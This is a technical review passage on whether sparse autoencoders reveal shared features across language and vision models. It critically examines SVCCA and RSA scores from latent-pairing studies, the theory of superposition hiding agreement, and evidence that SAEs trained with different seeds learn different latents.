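Two models may have learned the same features but mixed them differently in their activations. If SAEs undo this mixing, the models might look more alike through their SAEs than through their activations. Only some of the evidence supports this. Latents that fire on the same words in two language models have somewhat similar relative positions, but the highest reported similarity scores probably depend on a single direction in each dictionary. The direct comparisons of SAE codes with activations come from toy networks and vision models. SAEs trained on the same model with different random seeds also often differ in a large share of their latents.

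### Pairing latents across models

The latents of an SAE come in an arbitrary order, so the first latent in one SAE has nothing to do with the first latent in another. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired latents by when they fire and then tested whether the paired latents had similar relative positions. Their hypothesis is that two dictionaries can have the same arrangement, up to a rotation, even if their features are not identical. The method has six steps:

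1. Run the same 10,000 to 30,000 tokens of web text through both models and record how strongly each latent fires on each token.
2. For each latent in one SAE, find the latent in the other whose activations correlate with it most.
3. Discard pairs in which punctuation, spaces or padding appear among a latent's five strongest tokens.
4. Keep a pair only if the two latents share one of those five tokens, their correlation is at least 0.1, and no other latent has the same partner.
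5. Put the decoder directions of each SAE into a matrix, with paired latents in the same row, and compute SVCCA and RSA.
6. Repeat step 5 with random pairings.

Each point in this comparison is a latent, whereas most comparisons between models use one point per input. The pairing depends only on activations, so it doesn't directly force the decoder directions to agree.

| Models | Layers | Pairs kept | SVCCA | SVCCA, random pairs | RSA |
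|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B | 11 and 21 | typically 20% | 0.70 | 0.009 | 0.195 |
| Gemma 1 2B and its instruction-tuned version | 12 and 12 | about 50% | 0.84 | 0.008 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B | 25 and 25 | 7% | 0.3 | not given | not given |

Middle layers generally had the highest scores, and layer 0 showed no significant similarity to any other layer. Lan and colleagues also compared groups of latents that activate most strongly on tokens from one category, such as emotions or countries. The next table compares layer 3 of Pythia-70M with layer 5 of Pythia-160M, and layer 12 of Gemma 1 2B with layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B. The shuffled scores come from pairing latents at random within each group.

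| Group | Pythia latents | SVCCA | Shuffled | RSA | Gemma latents | SVCCA | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 228 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 105 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 51 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 36 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
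| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

All of these scores were significantly above the shuffled ones except the one for countries in Gemma (p = 0.07). The SVCCA scores look high, but the RSA scores for the same latents are mostly low.

### What the SVCCA score measured

The shuffled scores suggest an explanation. If SVCCA keeps only one direction from each dictionary, the score for $n$ random pairs is the absolute correlation between two unrelated lists of $n$ numbers. On average this is about

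$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi (n-1)}}$$

For the six Pythia groups, the formula gives 0.05, 0.07, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15 and 0.17. The reported values are the same except for the last, which is 0.15. Keeping two directions would raise the chance score to about 0.08 for time and 0.24 for emotions. The paper describes SVCCA as an average over the top correlations, but its numbers fit a comparison of one direction with one direction.

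In that case, an SVCCA of 0.70 means that the positions of paired latents along each dictionary's leading direction correlate at 0.70. That direction may capture very little of the dictionary's geometry. If the slope that Li and colleagues found for decoder directions at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B held across all 2,304 dimensions, the leading component would contain about 1% of the variance.

A shared leading direction could also have a fairly uninteresting cause. Paired latents fire on many of the same tokens, so they fire about equally often. If the leading direction in both models separates latents that fire often from those that fire rarely, the positions of paired latents will correlate even if the rest of the arrangement differs. A direction that separates code from English prose would have the same effect.

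The scores also change abruptly, as one might expect if they depend on a single direction. Removing latents that shared a partner raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35 for one pair of Pythia layers. For two SAEs trained on a small model of children's stories, removing latents that fired on full stops and padding raised it from 0.73 to 0.94. Removing the latents for seven randomly chosen tokens made no difference.

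RSA uses all the distances between latents, so it better measures the whole arrangement. The two Gemma 2 models score 0.195, far above the 0.0004 for random pairs, so their arrangements have something in common. This score may understate the agreement, because decoder directions have length one and are mostly close to perpendicular. Nearly all the distances are therefore about 1.41, and small errors can change their order.

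The highest RSA in the study, 0.76, was for 32 latents that respond to month names in the two Pythia models. The models could score about this high without sharing the order of the months. For example, the latents might split into two equal groups, with the same members in both models and with distances within a group always shorter than distances between groups. RSA would then be about 0.75 even if the two arrangements were otherwise unrelated. Checking whether neighbouring months are closest would distinguish this grouping from calendar order.

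RSA can also be higher because several latents fire on the same word. Of the 24 Pythia-70M latents in the emotions group, four fire on "free", four on "pain" and three on "smile". If the only similarity between the two models were that latents for the same word are closer to each other than to any others, RSA would be about 0.18, which explains part of the reported 0.46.

### Which latents survive the filters

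For most pairs of models, only 10 to 30% of latent pairs remained after filtering. Lan and colleagues don't claim that whole dictionaries match, and argue that forcing a match for a latent with no real counterpart would only add noise. Filtering is reasonable if the goal is to find similar parts of two dictionaries, but the resulting scores don't measure how similar the rest are. The researchers also adopted some of the filters after seeing that they raised the scores.

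The filters also make some agreement likely. If latents that fire in the same documents have similar decoder directions in both SAEs, as Li and colleagues found in one SAE, then pairing latents that fire on the same tokens will also pair latents with similar neighbours. The similarity between the models would still be real, but it could come from which words occur together in the text, as it could with raw activations.

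Random pairings are a weak baseline for this reason. As with raw activations, word embeddings would be a stricter baseline, with each latent represented by the word2vec vector of the token that activates it most strongly. Lan and colleagues suggest a different baseline for the semantic groups, consisting of equally large sets of well-correlated pairs from mixed categories.

Correlating activations token by token also requires both models to split text in the same way. The comparisons are therefore limited to models within the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families, which may share much of their training data. The Llama score of 0.3 is especially hard to interpret because only one of the two models is instruction-tuned and their SAEs differ in type and size (65,536 latents against 32,768). Any of these differences could have lowered the score.

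In an appendix, the researchers tested whether the sparsity of text is enough to produce similar SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and on a copy with random weights everywhere except the embedding layer. The SVCCA and RSA scores between the two sets of SAEs were very low, and only 1% of pairs survived the filters. This suggests that the model's training contributes to the similarity.

The control is less decisive than it sounds, because its SAEs were trained on only 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the published Pythia SAEs. In the paper's other comparisons using such briefly trained SAEs, only about 2 to 4% of pairs remained. Two such SAEs trained on the same Pythia-70M with different seeds had an average SVCCA of only 0.376 at matching layers. The control also compares a trained model with a random one, whereas testing what text alone can produce would require comparing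 SAEs from two different random models.

None of these experiments measures how similar the models' activations are, so they can show that two dictionaries have something in common, but not that the SAEs made the models look more alike.

### How superposition can hide agreement

*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) starts with measures that compare networks by matching single neurons. Suppose each neuron in one network responds to one feature, and each neuron in another responds equally to three. The best match then has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58. If one network groups the features as (1,2), (3,4) and so on, while the other groups them as (2,3), (4,5) and so on, the best matches have a correlation of 0.5. The networks represent the same features in both cases, so the score would be 1 if an SAE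 recovered those features exactly.

Matching individual neurons can give a low score even without superposition. If two networks each represent two features in two dimensions, and the second network's axes are rotated by 45 degrees, matched neurons have a correlation of 0.71. An SAE could recover the features and raise the score to 1 without changing how the features are arranged. RSA, CKA and Procrustes already ignore rotations, so they don't need this correction.

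Liu and colleagues show that superposition can lower RSA and CKA too. They write the activations of two models with the same features $z$ as $A_a z$ and $A_b z$. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, both measures are approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a G_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(G_b^2)}}, \qquad G = A^{\top}A$$

for a large number of inputs, with RSA computed from inner products. Each entry of $G$ is the inner product between two feature directions, so the score depends on how much the features overlap in each model.

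For example, suppose two models have the same three features, which have to fit into two dimensions. In one model, features 1 and 2 are perpendicular and feature 3 lies halfway between them. In the other, features 2 and 3 are perpendicular and feature 1 lies halfway between them. The formula gives 0.8 even though the features are the same. An SAE could still tell the features apart if each is rarely active, because they would seldom be active together.

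Tighter compression lowers the score much further. If both models assign $n$ features to $m$ dimensions at random, the expected score is about $m/(m+n+1)$. With 1,000 features, 32 of them active at a time, roughly 110 dimensions (up to a constant factor) should in theory be enough to recover every feature. The expected score at 110 dimensions is only 0.10.

The measures can even give a higher score to a pair of models that shares fewer features. By the same calculation, two models with 100 dimensions each that share all 1,000 features would score 0.09, while two models with 300 dimensions each that share only 700 of their 1,000 features would score 0.16. Liu and colleagues found this kind of reversal in simulations.

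They also suggest it could help explain why larger models look more alike, since a larger model has to compress its features less. Compression should distort local neighbourhoods less than long distances, which would fit the stronger evidence for local convergence, but they haven't yet worked out the theory for local measures.

Language models are more alike than they would be if their features overlapped randomly and independently. With 32,768 features in 768 dimensions, the expected score would then be 0.02, but Hu and colleagues found calibrated CKA above 0.7 for concepts in most pairs of language models. Either a few strong features dominate those comparisons, or features overlap in similar ways in different models. The second would make sense if overlaps depend on which features occur together, as they did in the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained. Liu and colleagues acknowledge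 that their calculation doesn't cover models with related overlaps.

A more basic problem with saying that superposition "hides" agreement is that the inner products in $G$ are themselves part of the global arrangement. In the three-feature example, the two models differ in which feature lies between the other two. Comparing SAE codes would remove this difference and show that the features match. That helps establish whether two models have the same features, but not whether they arrange those features in the same way.

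### Tests on toy networks and vision models

Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two networks in a pair differed only in their random seed, but they usually combined the features differently, and most neurons had a correlation below 0.5 with their best match in the other network. They then trained an SAE on each network. Replacing neurons with SAE latents raised the matching score substantially for 16 and 32 neurons. It lowered the score for 8 neurons, where the two networks had fewer features in common.

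They repeated the test on two kinds of image classifier, ResNet50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, with two seeds of each. The matching score rose at both ViT layers and at the deeper ResNet50 layer, but fell at the intermediate ResNet50 layer. The researchers suggest that features at the intermediate layer may already be fairly separate, so the SAE's errors outweigh the benefit of separating them further.

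The results for linear regression, which ignores rotations, are more relevant to arrangement:

| Predicting | Compared with predicting neurons from neurons |
|---|---|
| One network's neurons from the other's SAE latents | generally better |
| One network's SAE latents from the other's SAE latents | worse, except in the toy network with 32 neurons |
| Human brain responses from SAE latents | 13.9% better for ResNet50, 3.5% better for ViT |

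The brain results are for one person viewing natural images, and the other three showed similar patterns. The second row comes closest to comparing two models' codes, and there the SAEs usually made the networks look less alike. Longon and colleagues think that the errors of the two SAEs add up and that redundant latents make the regression harder.

Liu and colleagues obtained better results with SAEs trained on artificial activations, where the true features were known. These activations compressed 1,024 features, with 32 or 64 active at a time. Two SAEs trained without the true features produced codes that agreed with each other much better than the activations did. Agreement was close to the best achievable score as long as there were enough dimensions to recover the features.

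The experiments on real networks compared layers of two vision models, DINO and CLIP. In most cases, one model's SAE code predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. The abstract also mentions language models, but the experiments cover only vision encoders.

This gain is weak evidence about superposition because the researchers trained the two SAEs together. The loss required each model's code to reconstruct both its own activations and the other model's, so training rewarded codes that predict the other model. The codes also had twice as many dimensions as the activations, which gives a linear regression more predictors. A fairer test would train the SAEs separately and compare them with a random encoder of the same size, a baseline that Longon and colleagues used.

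### Different seeds, different latents

If SAEs recovered a model's true features, two SAEs trained on the same model should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on one feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting weights.

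The paper paired latents using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. A latent counted as shared if its partner was the same whether latents were matched by encoder or decoder direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. Only 42% of latents were shared. For a Llama 3 8B SAE with about 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. Across nine seeds of the Pythia SAE, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one SAE.

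The unmatched latents were harder to interpret on average, but some were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest counterpart in the other SAE, with an alignment of 0.10, fired on characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations, but not a universal list of a model's features.

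Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position* that good training choices can make SAEs much more consistent. For TopK SAEs on language-model activations, they report an average cosine similarity of about 0.80 between paired latents. However, this average can be high even if many latents have no real counterpart. If 60% of pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the rest had 0.5, the average would be 0.79. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average similarity, the fraction of latents with a close match and the stricter shared fraction separately.

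Song and colleagues also support their position with a theorem. Two SAEs must learn the same dictionary if the data are varied enough and both SAEs use exactly $k$ latents per input, reconstruct the data perfectly and never give two codes the same reconstruction. The theorem guarantees this for a particular set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ examples, where $n$ is the number of latents. With 32,768 latents and $k=32$, this is more than $10^{200}$. Far fewer examples can be enough in practice. In a toy test with 16 features, where the theorem's set has 940,800 examples, TopK SAEs recovered the features with a score of 0.97 from 50,000.

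In that test, standard ReLU SAEs scored only 0.63. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite on language models, where ReLU SAEs with an $\ell_1$ penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also found that ReLU SAEs shared more latents than TopK SAEs in every model where it tested both. The toy test gave the TopK SAE the correct number of features and the correct $k$, but nobody knows these values for a real model.

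Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, provide the most detailed measurements. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, latents reappeared about 75% of the time, but most reappeared in either nearly every SAE or almost none.

| Source | SAEs | What the score counts | Agreement between seeds |
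|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, TopK, 32,768 latents | matching encoder and decoder directions | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 latents | matching encoder and decoder directions | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, TopK, 16,384 latents | a similar decoder direction | about 75% |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | GPT-2, TopK | shared latents | 46.5% |
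| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | GPT-2, ReLU with $\ell_1$ | shared latents | 75.3% |
| Song and colleagues | language model, TopK | average cosine similarity | about 0.80 |

The matching rule probably explains only a small part of this range. Paulo and Belrose found almost the same shared fraction when they used each latent's closest counterpart instead of a one-to-one pairing. They also found that larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced this fraction, while longer training increased it.

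The percentage of latents that match across seeds can be misleading on its own, because it can fall while the number of matches rises. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, the percentage fell from 91.8% in an SAE with 512 latents to 54.5% in one with 32,768, but the number of matching latents rose from 470 to 17,856.

Other training methods may reduce the problem. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) calculates a sparse code for each input separately and reports more consistent dictionaries and codes for vision and language models. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many SAEs and used the most repeatable ones to initialize a new SAE, which reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one.

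### How latents can differ while the arrangement agrees

Suppose the weekdays lie on a circle, and an SAE represents the plane of the circle with three latents spaced 120 degrees apart. A second SAE also uses three evenly spaced latents, but they are rotated by 60 degrees relative to the first SAE's. Each of its decoder directions has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the nearest ones in the first SAE, so no latent counts as shared. Yet both SAEs can reconstruct every weekday perfectly, and the distances between decoder directions are the same in both.

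The same thing can happen whenever several latents cover one region of activation space. If both SAEs' errors are small compared with the distances between concepts, their reconstructions must have almost the same arrangement, but their codes may be arranged differently.

In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents, which rarely reappeared across seeds, covered about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for stable ones. The space the unstable latents covered was similar from one seed to another. A classifier trained to recognise them by their directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another. This suggests that the unstable latents of different SAEs cover the same difficult region but divide it up differently.

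However, 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions is still about 460. A random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of the squared length of any given direction, so some overlap between seeds is inevitable. Two SAEs can also cover the same subspace but arrange concepts differently within it, so a shared subspace is weaker evidence than matching distances between centroids.

The unstable latents fired on about 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable latents, and often responded to surface patterns such as word fragments or punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstructions and the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable latents.

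Important latents aren't always stable, though. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2 with different seeds shared only 5.8% of their 50 top-ranked latents, compared with 46.5% of the whole dictionary. In a modified version called a bypass SAE, the share for the top 50 rose to 79.1%, while the share for the dictionary hardly changed. Since ordinary SAEs reconstruct the dominant component of the activations almost perfectly, different seeds may reproduce it with different latents.

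Disagreement between seeds also limits what a comparison between models can show. If two SAEs trained on one model have a similarity of 0.4, a similarity of 0.4 between two models might mean that the models differ no more than those two SAEs do. Researchers should train several SAEs per model, changing only the seed, and compare the scores between models with the scores between seeds. They should also compute the same measure on the raw activations and calibrate both scores against chance, since the chance level can be different for codes and activations. Researchers need to take these steps before they can conclude that the SAEs made the models look more alike, even if the codes score higher than the activations.

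Published SAEs can't always provide this baseline. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. The shared seed probably matters little when the models have different widths, as Gemma 2 2B and 9B do. But it could make SAEs for a base model and its instruction-tuned version look more alike, because their decoder directions may have had the same initial values.
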